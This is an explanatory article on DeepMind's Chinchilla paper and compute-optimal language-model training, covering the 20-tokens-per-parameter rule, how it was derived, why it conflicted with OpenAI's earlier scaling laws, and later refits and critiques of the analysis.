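# The Chinchilla paper and compute-optimal training of language models

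## What did the Chinchilla paper claim, and what did its test model show?

DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, built the large language model Chinchilla to test a prediction about how best to divide training computation between model size and amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) set out the prediction and reported the test in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They argued that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text, and that a smaller model trained on more text would perform better for the same amount of computation. They concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so a developer who doubles one should double the other. Their estimates work out to about 20 tokens (word pieces) of text for each parameter (adjustable number) in the model. The work, usually called the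 Chinchilla paper, won an Outstanding Paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS under the title *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*.

### Size, text, loss and compute

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are usually short words or pieces of longer ones, and DeepMind's models used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. D is the number of tokens a model trains on. N, the model's size, is its number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts.

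During training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and an optimizer then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures how poor the predictions are by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to each correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Some benchmarks report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which would be 8 for the same model and is also better when lower.

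Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that training takes. A short formula from OpenAI gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the formula by counting the operations needed for a single token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter, or 2N in total. Learning from the prediction takes about twice as many, adding 4N for a total of 6N per token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives that doubling from the matrix algebra. Each layer needs one calculation to find how its own parameters should change and another, equally large, to pass the error signal back to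 the layer before it. The formula ignores some smaller operations, but when Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations one by one for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times the estimate.

Now suppose a developer has a fixed number of chips for a fixed number of weeks. This fixes C, and since C depends on the product of N and D, a larger model has to train on less text. With 5 × 10²³ operations, a model of 280 billion parameters can train on about 300 billion tokens, one of 70 billion on about 1.2 trillion, and one of 10 billion on about 8 trillion. A model at the small end lacks the capacity to use so much text, while one at the large end stops training with a lot still to learn. The compute-optimal split, the one with the lowest loss for that budget, is somewhere between them, and the Chinchilla paper is an attempt to find it.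 Developers had to choose N and D beforehand because they could usually afford to train a model of this size only once.

### Training practice before 2022

The developers of the largest models had mostly settled on the same amount of text, whatever the size of the model. These are the figures that Hoffmann and colleagues collected, with the ratio worked out:

| Model | Developer | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter |
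|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The Chinchilla paper's list also includes Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters and 168 billion training tokens. The token count is doubtful, since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives 674 billion, but even the higher figure is only about 5 tokens per parameter.

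Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute to make models larger. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, cited their analysis as the reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. Brown and colleagues trained all eight GPT-3 models on the same 300 billion tokens, so the smallest, with 125 million parameters, had 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest had fewer than two.

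Developers had not run out of text either. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), the paper on Gopher, described a collection called MassiveText that held about 2.35 trillion tokens. The team used less than 13 percent of it to train Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that these models were badly undertrained, meaning that they had trained on fewer tokens than is compute-optimal for their size. They estimated that a model the size of GPT-3 would be the right choice only with 6.7 times the compute used to train Gopher, and that it should then train on 3.7 trillion tokens. For a model the size of Gopher, they estimated 17 times Gopher's compute and 5.9 trillion tokens.

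### The test

DeepMind tested this against Gopher, which it had built, so it could reuse Gopher's data, code and evaluations. From more than 400 smaller training runs, Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They chose the top of that range and trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. Both models have 80 layers, but Chinchilla's are half as wide. The parameter count grows with the square of the width, so Chinchilla is about a quarter of Gopher's size.

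Hoffmann and colleagues describe the two budgets as the same, which is approximately true. The formula gives:

- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ operations
- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

On these figures, Chinchilla used 17 percent more compute than Gopher. The paper's more exact count for Gopher is 5.76 × 10²³, which narrows the gap to about 2 percent, but this compares a careful count for Gopher with a rough one for Chinchilla. (Rae and colleagues had earlier reported 6.3 × 10²³, which includes calculations repeated to save memory.) The token counts are also round numbers. In *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, a DeepMind blog post from April 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues put Chinchilla at 1.3 trillion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives 1.34 trillion for Chinchilla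 and 325 billion for Gopher, which puts the compute budgets 3 percent apart.

Even 17 percent more compute should lower the loss by less than 1 percent, according to the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for how loss falls as compute grows. Chinchilla improved by more than that on every part of the Pile, a collection of test texts from varied sources. The improvement was measured in bits per byte, a form of the loss that allows for differences in how models split up text. Bits per byte fell by about 3 percent on mathematics problems, the smallest gain, and by 16 percent on books from Project Gutenberg.

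### The scores

Later models have outperformed both Gopher and Chinchilla, so the scores below are mainly useful for comparing the two. All scores are percentages of correct answers, except those in the last row.

| Test | Content | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h | reading comprehension | 71.6 | 82.3 |
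| Natural Questions | factual questions, answered from memory | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| LAMBADA | the last word of a passage | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| HellaSwag | everyday common sense | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| WikiText-103 | perplexity on Wikipedia articles (lower is better) | 7.75 | 7.16 |

MMLU covered the widest range of subjects. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of its 57 tasks, equally well on two, and worse on four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. Neither model scored above 43 percent on any of those four, and guessing would score about 25 percent, so they are weak evidence that Gopher was really better at them. Chinchilla's average was also higher than the 63.4 percent that a panel of 73 forecasters had predicted for the best model in June 2023, which was still more than a year away. Chinchilla also did worse than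 Gopher on only four BIG-bench tasks.

Chinchilla's gains over Gopher were large in reading comprehension and factual recall but small in common sense, where the two models tied on PIQA. MT-NLG, which has more than seven times as many parameters as Chinchilla, has published scores on four of the common-sense tests. It beat Chinchilla only on PIQA, where it scored 82.0.

Chinchilla predicted the training text better than Gopher did, but its output was about as toxic. Hoffmann and colleagues had each model write 25,000 samples without a prompt and scored their toxicity from 0 to 1 with an automatic classifier. The mean score was 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

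A larger model can still beat a smaller one if it is trained with enough additional compute. Google's PaLM, which came out shortly after Chinchilla, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 768 billion tokens with roughly five times Chinchilla's compute. It did better than Chinchilla on a range of tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote in their blog post that their method predicted this. The method also predicted that a model with 140 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens, would have been a better use of PaLM's compute.

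### How clean was the comparison?

The two models differed in several ways besides how they divided the budget between size and text, and at least two of those other differences favoured Chinchilla.

The more serious difference is in how the computer stored the parameters. Gopher kept them in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16. Late in their work, Rae and colleagues found that many of Gopher's parameters had gone many steps without changing because each update was too small to survive rounding, and that this had hurt the model. They advised others to keep a more precise 32-bit copy for the updates, and Chinchilla's developers did so. Gopher therefore performed somewhat worse than a 280-billion-parameter model could have, for reasons unrelated to the amount of text.

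Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer, AdamW, where Gopher had used Adam. In an appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues tested both changes by training a 680-million-parameter model with each optimizer, with and without the 32-bit copy. The Chinchilla recipe clearly outperformed the Gopher recipe. In a separate comparison at 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, AdamW again did better, although it overtook Adam only about 80 percent of the way through training. Hoffmann and colleagues call these differences minor. But the experiments used models at least 50 times smaller than Chinchilla, and nobody retrained Gopher with the new recipe, so it is hard to know how much of the 7.6-point lead on MMLU comes from the recipe.

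The remaining changes look less important. The new tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, shared 94 percent of its vocabulary with the old one, though the authors found that it helped with mathematics and chemistry. The data mix had slightly more books and code and slightly less web text and Wikipedia.

Another problem is leakage, where the training text includes passages from the tests, or close copies of them, and the model can score well from memory. This is more likely when a model trains on more than four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues urged caution about the Pile and WikiText-103 results for this reason, and put more weight on MMLU, BIG-bench and question answering, where they thought leakage was less of a concern. That seems right, so the perplexity figures should count for less than the exam scores.

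The team also compared only one pair of large models. Repeat runs were too expensive, and the team tested nothing between its small experiments and the full-sized model. A single pair can show that 70 billion parameters with 1.4 trillion tokens is a better split than 280 billion with 300 billion, but not that 70 billion is the best size, since a model of 40 or 100 billion might have done better still.

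A much smaller experiment in the same paper gives some evidence about why Chinchilla outperformed Gopher. The team trained two models with 10²¹ operations each, using the same batch size, learning rate and proportions. One had 2.8 billion parameters and the other had 4.74 billion, close to the size given by Kaplan and colleagues' formula. By the 6ND estimate, the first was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter and the second on about 7. The smaller model finished with the lower loss, so moving compute from size to text helped when the recipe was held fixed. It is reasonable to think that this shift also accounts for a good part of Chinchilla's lead, though we can't determine how large a part from the published experiments.

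### Why the smaller model is cheaper to run

Besides scoring better than Gopher, Chinchilla needs less computation to run because it is smaller. Running a trained model (inference) involves only the prediction step, which takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. That is roughly 560 billion operations per token for Gopher and 140 billion for Chinchilla.

Chinchilla also needs a quarter as much memory for its parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, compared with 560 for Gopher's. DeepMind trained Gopher on chips with 16 gibibytes of memory per core, so holding the parameters alone would take at least 33 cores for Gopher and 9 for Chinchilla. Fine-tuning, or further training on a specific task, takes about a quarter as much computation for the same amount of text. The main training run happens once, but these savings recur every time someone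 uses or adapts the model.

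## How did the authors reach 20 tokens per parameter, and why had an earlier study disagreed?

The 400-odd training runs behind Chinchilla's size used models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and between 5 and 500 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the compute-optimal model size and amount of text each follow a power law:

N_opt ∝ C^a and D_opt ∝ C^b

On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. Since C is roughly 6ND, the two exponents add up to 1. If both are 0.5, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 3.2 times larger and train it on about 3.2 times more text. If the exponent for model size, a, is higher than 0.5, the model should grow faster than the training text. The team estimated a in three ways.

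### The envelope method

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from near zero during a short warmup and then lower it gradually, often along a cosine curve, so training ends with small steps. The loss falls as the rate comes down, so a model partway through a long run does worse than one that has finished a shorter run after the same number of tokens.

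The team trained models ranging from 70 million to 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest, and lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak in each run. They then plotted loss against compute for every run. At 1,500 amounts of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had been trained on by that point. The power laws fitted to these points had a = 0.50 and b = 0.50.

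At every amount of compute, the best model was one in the last 15 percent of its training run, when its learning rate had already come down.

### The IsoFLOP method

For this method the team fixed the compute budget and varied the model size. They used nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained each model on as many tokens as the budget allowed. At the largest budget, a model with 1 billion parameters would get 500 billion tokens and one with 16 billion would get 31 billion. The team matched the learning-rate schedule to each run's length and used only the final loss.

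At each budget, loss falls and then rises as model size increases, because the smaller models have too few parameters and the larger ones are trained on too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each curve, took the model size at its lowest point, and fitted a power law through the nine results. This gave a = 0.49 and b = 0.51.

The IsoFLOP method is the most direct way to answer the question, but nine points don't determine the slope, a, very precisely. When the team refitted random samples of the data, a mostly fell between 0.46 and 0.53. Gopher's budget was almost 200 times the largest of the nine budgets tested, and extrapolating that far with a = 0.53 gives a model nearly 50% larger than with a = 0.46.

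The team also repeated the analysis on C4 (a collection of cleaned web pages) and on computer code from GitHub, using four budgets for each. They found a = 0.50 for C4 and 0.53 for code. Equal scaling therefore doesn't seem to depend much on the type of text, at least while the model reads each passage only once.

### The parametric fit

The third method uses the final losses from both sets of runs and fits one formula to all of them:

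L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Even with perfect knowledge of the language, nobody can always tell which word comes next.
- A/N^α is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text, and shrinks as D grows.

Hoffmann and colleagues searched for the five constants that brought the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. They scored the errors with a Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers, and started the search from many values to avoid getting stuck on a poor fit. They found E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, with exponents of 0.34 for model size (α) and 0.28 for the amount of training text (β). *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the exponents to four decimal places, as α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849.

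With these constants, Gopher has a size penalty of 0.053 and a text penalty of 0.221, while Chinchilla's penalties are 0.085 and 0.142. Chinchilla's smaller size therefore raises its predicted loss by 0.032, but its additional text lowers it by 0.078.

To find the best split for a fixed budget, substitute D = C/(6N), so that the loss depends only on N:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

At the bottom of the valley the slope is zero. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying through by N gives

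αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Here a slightly larger model would reduce the size penalty by exactly as much as it increased the text penalty. Solving for N and D gives

N_opt = G × (C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The exponent for size has the text exponent, β, in the numerator because when the text penalty shrinks quickly, a little more text is enough, and most of the extra compute can go into size.

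For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, C/6 is 9.6 × 10²². The constants give a = 0.456 and G = 1.30, so the best model has about 40 billion parameters and trains on about 2.4 trillion tokens. That is 59 tokens per parameter, about three times the famous ratio. (The extra digits matter: with α and β rounded to 0.34 and 0.28, the same calculation gives 32 billion parameters.)

### Where the number 20 comes from

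The main text of the Chinchilla paper contains no rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues gave their advice as exponents and as tables of model sizes with the compute and text that each would need. Dividing tokens by parameters in those tables gives these ratios:

| Parameters | Envelope method | IsoFLOP method | Parametric fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
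| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
| 280 billion | 21 | 25 | 72 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |
| 10 trillion | 22 | 29 | 143 |

Only the envelope method supports a single ratio of tokens to parameters at every scale, because it is the only method whose exponents for the two are almost exactly equal. With a = 0.49, the ratio rises slowly as compute increases, and with a = 0.46 it rises faster.

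The other source of the number is Chinchilla itself, which was trained on exactly 20 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues trace the ratio to the model in *Chinchilla Scaling*. But Chinchilla's developers chose a model size at the top of their predicted range partly for data and computing efficiency. If they had built the 40-billion-parameter model at the bottom of the range, the rule of thumb might well have been 60.

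For Gopher's compute budget, the envelope method predicts 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, and the IsoFLOP method predicts a little over 60 billion parameters. The parametric fit, made from largely the same runs, predicts 40 billion. The team linked this gap to a bend in their data. When they fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the envelope points, the slopes differed, and the optimal models at larger budgets were smaller than a single straight line would predict. The parametric formula matched the low-compute runs less well, so the Huber loss treated them as outliers and gave them less weight, which increased the influence of the high-compute runs.

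They left the bend for future work and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. Either the bend is real and the best ratio at Gopher's budget is closer to 60 tokens per parameter than to 20, or something is wrong with the parametric fit.

### What the OpenAI study had found

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had studied the same question and found a = 0.73. On that estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. They summed up their view as "Big models may be more important than big data."

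The difference grows with the budget. At 10²¹ operations, the OpenAI formula gives a best size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the envelope method gives 2.86 billion. When both are extended in the same way to Gopher's budget, the OpenAI formula gives about 485 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, while the envelope method gives 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues had seen a sign that their trend could not continue. They recommended adding text so slowly as compute grew that the predicted loss eventually fell below the minimum their own formula allowed for that amount of text. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ operations, one and a half times Gopher's budget, give or take a factor of ten. They speculated that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. Given the Chinchilla result, a simpler explanation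 is that they recommended too little text.

### DeepMind's explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning-rate schedule. The OpenAI team had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for nearly all of their models. To find a model's loss after 10 billion tokens, they took the loss at that point in the longer run, when the learning rate had barely begun to fall. A run planned to end at 10 billion tokens would have reached a lower loss, so short training looked less effective than it is. The error matters most at small compute budgets, where the best runs are short. The estimated best model size is therefore too small at those budgets and grows too fast as compute increases.

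To support this explanation, the DeepMind team trained models with learning-rate schedules up to five times longer than the run itself, and found that a schedule more than 25 percent too long clearly raised the loss. They also pointed to a difference in model size, since most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million.

The team trained models of 2.80 billion and 4.74 billion parameters with 10²¹ operations each, and the smaller one did better. This shows that the OpenAI formula recommended too large a model, but not why, since the team used the same recipe for both. The schedule experiment doesn't settle the cause either. A badly matched schedule raises the loss, but it changes the best model size only if it hurts some sizes more than others.

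Kaplan and colleagues had tried different learning-rate schedules on a model with 3 million parameters, and concluded that the choice was "mostly irrelevant" as long as the schedule included a warmup and a final decay. But that conclusion applied to full-length runs, and their compute-optimal models stop when the decay has hardly started, long before the end of a run.

### Reproducing the disagreement

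Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) by reproducing OpenAI's result and then changing one thing at a time. They did more than 900 training runs, using 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. They started from an exponent of 0.88, which the OpenAI team measured before correcting for batch size (the amount of text per update). The published 0.73 includes that correction.

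These are the results on RefinedWeb, one of the collections. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it, except that the last row goes back to a learning rate with no decay. The right-hand column shows how far the best ratio varied across compute budgets.

| Setup | Exponent a | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's setup, reproduced | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
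| Warmup shortened | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned, constant learning rate | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The output layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out when they counted parameters and compute. This hardly matters for a large model, but a small model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens does most of its computation in that layer. The smallest model in the reproduction has 5.2 million parameters with the output layer and 0.3 million without it. From the smallest model to the largest, size grows 174-fold with the output layer and about 2,500-fold without it. Leaving the layer out therefore makes the best model size appear to grow much faster with compute than it does.

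The warmup lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, regardless of model size. For many small models, this was longer than the whole compute-optimal run. They had to train on extra text to get past the warmup, which inflated the estimate of the optimal amount of text at small compute budgets and made that amount appear to grow slowly as budgets increased. Porian and colleagues fixed this by giving each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

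Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, as DeepMind had proposed, changed the exponent by only 0.03. Tuning the optimizer had a larger effect. With OpenAI's batch size, the best small models trained for only a few hundred updates, so the team chose a batch size, a learning rate and one of AdamW's averaging settings for each model size. This brought the exponent to 0.497 without any decay. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget, the resulting law predicts a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's.

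In the same experiments, decaying the learning rate did lower the loss, and the benefit grew with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues were therefore right that a model trains better when the schedule fits the run, but this explains little of the disagreement over model size and the amount of training text. They were also partly right about the cause if "learning-rate schedule" is read generously to include the warmup, but their own experiment varied only the decay.

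This evidence has limits. The runs are about as large as OpenAI's but much smaller than DeepMind's. The team also tuned the optimizer on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour that ratio, although they checked and expect the effect to be small. The order of the changes affects how much each one appears to contribute, so the table doesn't show exactly how much of the disagreement each one caused.

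### The same error, found by algebra

Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion while training almost no models. They assumed DeepMind's fitted formula was true and worked out what the OpenAI team would have measured. OpenAI's parameter count excluded the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary, so Pearce and Song worked out how that count relates to the total. They then used OpenAI's way of counting to simulate training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.6 billion. With the constants from the Chinchilla paper, the best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.74, close to OpenAI's 0.73. The same constants give 0.46 when all parameters are counted.

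They confirmed this with five tiny models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without. Training each model with six decay schedules of different lengths instead of one raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind's explanation predicts a decrease.

Many models use a single table for both the embeddings in this account and the output layer in the other, and OpenAI's probably did. Looking up a token in the table takes almost no compute, but using it to score every possible next token takes a lot, so the missing compute is in the output layer.

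The two studies disagree about whether this omission is enough to explain the gap. In the simulation, the way of counting and the small scale produce nearly all of it. In the larger experiments, counting the output layer still left an exponent of about 0.7, and the warmup also had to change to close the rest of the gap. Porian and colleagues also restored the long warmup and the incomplete count, but kept their tuned optimizer to stand in for OpenAI's batch-size correction. They got an exponent of 0.717, close to the published 0.73.

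This last result is the best evidence of the cause because it comes from real training at about OpenAI's scale, whereas the simulation is built on DeepMind's formula. It suggests that the uncounted output layer and the long warmup were the main reasons for the published 0.73. Both errors shrink as models grow. The OpenAI team measured the slope on models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, small enough for these errors to distort it, and developers then applied it to models more than a hundred times larger.

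## What errors were found in the analysis, and does the rule survive them?

The error was in the parametric fit. In April 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted DeepMind's loss formula to data they recovered from one of the Chinchilla paper's figures. For Gopher's compute budget, their constants give 18 tokens per parameter, while the published constants give 59. Researchers have since questioned the parameter counts, the IsoFLOP method and the formula itself, and some of those objections are harder to settle.

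### Refitting the formula from a figure

DeepMind had not released the losses of its training runs as numbers, but the paper includes a scatter plot in which each dot represents a run. A dot's position gives the run's compute and model size, and its colour gives the final loss. The plot is a vector graphic, so the file stores each dot's coordinates and colour. Besiroglu and colleagues extracted these, then used the axis labels to convert the coordinates into compute and model size, and the colour scale to convert the colours into losses. They calculated the token counts from C = 6ND. They recovered 245 of the 400-odd runs this way.

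They set aside five of them. These had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of other runs with similar compute, for no clear reason. To the remaining 240 they applied DeepMind's own fitting procedure:

| Constant | Chinchilla paper | Epoch's refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
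| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α (size) | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β (text) | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

In the refit, the size exponent hardly changes, but the text exponent is much higher, so the text penalty shrinks faster and the best model needs less text. The refit gives a = 0.513 and G = 0.12. At Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, the best model has about 72 billion parameters and trains on 1.3 trillion tokens, which almost exactly matches Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built.

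Both sets of constants predict nearly the same loss for Gopher, 1.97 and 2.00. The refit raises the floor (E) by 0.12 and lowers the text penalty from 0.22 to 0.13. This shift barely changes the predicted loss for a model like Gopher, but it changes the best ratio threefold.

### Rounding and early stopping

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes, one of which was rounding. The printed paper gives β as 0.28, while comments in its source file give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the printed exponent makes the text penalty 13 percent too large, because D^0.0049 is about 1.13. Log-likelihood, a measure of how well a formula fits the data (higher is better), is 562 with the rounded constants, 838 with the unrounded ones and 880 with the refit. Rounding therefore accounts for most of the poor fit, but the remaining gap of 42 is far too large to be chance. Rounding also cannot explain the 59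 tokens per parameter, which come from the unrounded constants.

The other cause was the optimizer, the routine that searched for the best constants by adjusting them step by step until the improvement fell below a set threshold. The DeepMind team had averaged the errors over their runs instead of summing them. Averaging doesn't change which constants are best, but with more than 400 runs it makes every improvement more than 400 times smaller, so the routine stopped too soon. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, confirmed this after Epoch published the first version of its analysis.

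Early stopping also explains why the original confidence interval for a, the exponent for model size, was so narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an 80 percent interval of 0.454 to 0.455, which excludes 0.456, the value their own constants imply. Epoch's interval, from 240 runs, is about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, matching the original width would take 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated their interval by refitting random resamples of the data, but each refit stopped close to where it started, so they all gave nearly the same answer.

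The correction removed the conflict among DeepMind's three methods. The bend that Hoffmann and colleagues saw in their data may still exist, but the parametric fit is no longer evidence for it.

Following the faulty fit would not have wasted much compute. By the refitted formula, a model of 40 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens has a loss only 0.0035 higher than the best model for Gopher's budget, and the best split could reach the same loss with about 12 percent less compute. The errors in the constants mattered more to researchers who had built on them. Besiroglu and colleagues list studies that had used the published values, including some of Epoch's own. These studies cover inference costs, carbon emissions and the supply of text.

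### How good is the reconstruction?

Besiroglu and colleagues read their data off a figure, which limited its accuracy. The colour scale has only 256 shades, so each recovered loss is accurate to about 0.01. The model-size axis has no tick marks, so they had to assume that the middle of each label marked its value.

Later that April, *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024), a post on the blog *The Shape of Code*, extracted the points again from the original file and got model sizes about 10 percent different from Epoch's. Most of the difference arose because the blogger took a reference line to mark 40 billion parameters when it was really at 39.55 billion, as Besiroglu had suggested in reply. But Epoch had also misplaced three axis labels, an error of about 3 percent in model size at 10 billion parameters and 8 percent at 100 million. After the blogger corrected the labels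 and refitted the formula, both exponents were unchanged to two decimal places.

The five discarded runs are a bigger worry. Besiroglu and colleagues report that including them gives a best ratio of 25.6 tokens per parameter, and conclude that little has changed. However, the constants they print for that fit give a ratio of only about 6 at Gopher's compute budget. The fit's value for B is 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, so the data hardly determine it. There is a good case for dropping runs so far from any sensible ratio, but the close match to Chinchilla partly depends on that choice.

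Besiroglu and colleagues found that, even without those runs, the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more.

### Miscounted parameters

The sizes of DeepMind's models were also in doubt. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the parameter counts of 50 models from the layers, widths and attention heads listed in the Chinchilla paper. A standard formula gave a lower count than the one reported for all 50 models, by 7.4 percent on average and by up to 15.2 percent. Counting five attention matrices in each layer, instead of the standard formula's four, reproduced 44 of the 50 reported sizes, so the gap looks like a consistent difference in counting rather than a series of separate mistakes.

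The choice of model sizes made little difference to the result. Using Epoch's code, Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the loss formula with the reported sizes, the standard sizes and the five-matrix sizes, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. For each tenfold increase in compute, the ratio fell by about 1.2 with the reported sizes and by 0.6 with the standard sizes. Both trends are small compared with the uncertainty.

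They then distorted the counts on purpose to see what would break the rule:

- **Multiplying every count by the same factor** changes the ratio but keeps it the same at every budget. By the formula for the optimum, doubling all the counts would roughly halve the ratio.
- **Adding the same number to every count** affects small models most, and makes the ratio rise with compute. Subtracting a number makes it fall. Kaplan and colleagues made an error of this kind when they left out the output layer.
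- **Stretching or shrinking the differences between small and large models** also makes the ratio drift with compute.
- **Adding random noise** makes the estimate less certain and pushes the ratio up.

The rule survives DeepMind's discrepancy because the discrepancy is mostly of the first kind. However, all these tests reuse the same training runs and formula, so they can't reveal a problem with either.

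### Fitting a parabola to a lopsided curve

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the IsoFLOP method, which is probably the most widely used of the three. This method takes the lowest point of a fitted parabola as the best model size.

A parabola is symmetric, but the loss curve usually isn't, because the size penalty shapes one side and the text penalty the other. If α and β are equal, the loss rises equally fast on both sides of the best size (on a logarithmic scale), and the parabola's lowest point is exactly at the best size. If they differ, one side of the loss curve is steeper. The fitted parabola must be equally steep on both sides, so its lowest point shifts toward the gentler side of the loss curve.

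For text models this shift is small. Czech and colleagues generated noise-free data from the published Chinchilla formula and applied the IsoFLOP method. With model sizes from one-sixteenth to 16 times the best size, the method underestimated the best amount of text by about 5 percent. The error was 0.3 percent with sizes between half and twice the best. The shift is the same at every budget, so it doesn't change the exponents.

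Poorly centred experiments do more harm. Researchers don't know the best model size beforehand, so they may test mostly models that are too large or too small. If that error grows with the compute budget, it changes the estimated exponent, and predictions get worse the further researchers extrapolate.

Czech and colleagues looked for such errors in the experiments behind Meta's Llama 3, whose largest model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. They read the data off Meta's figure and compared the IsoFLOP method with a direct fit of the loss formula. The IsoFLOP method recommended about 60 percent more text than the direct fit, and so a smaller model with about 2.6 times as many tokens per parameter. They estimated the waste at 6.5 percent of the compute, or $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million. The dollar estimate assumes that an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at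 half its peak speed. That peak seems to be the one for sparse or 8-bit arithmetic, and at the ordinary 16-bit rate the cost would be about twice as high.

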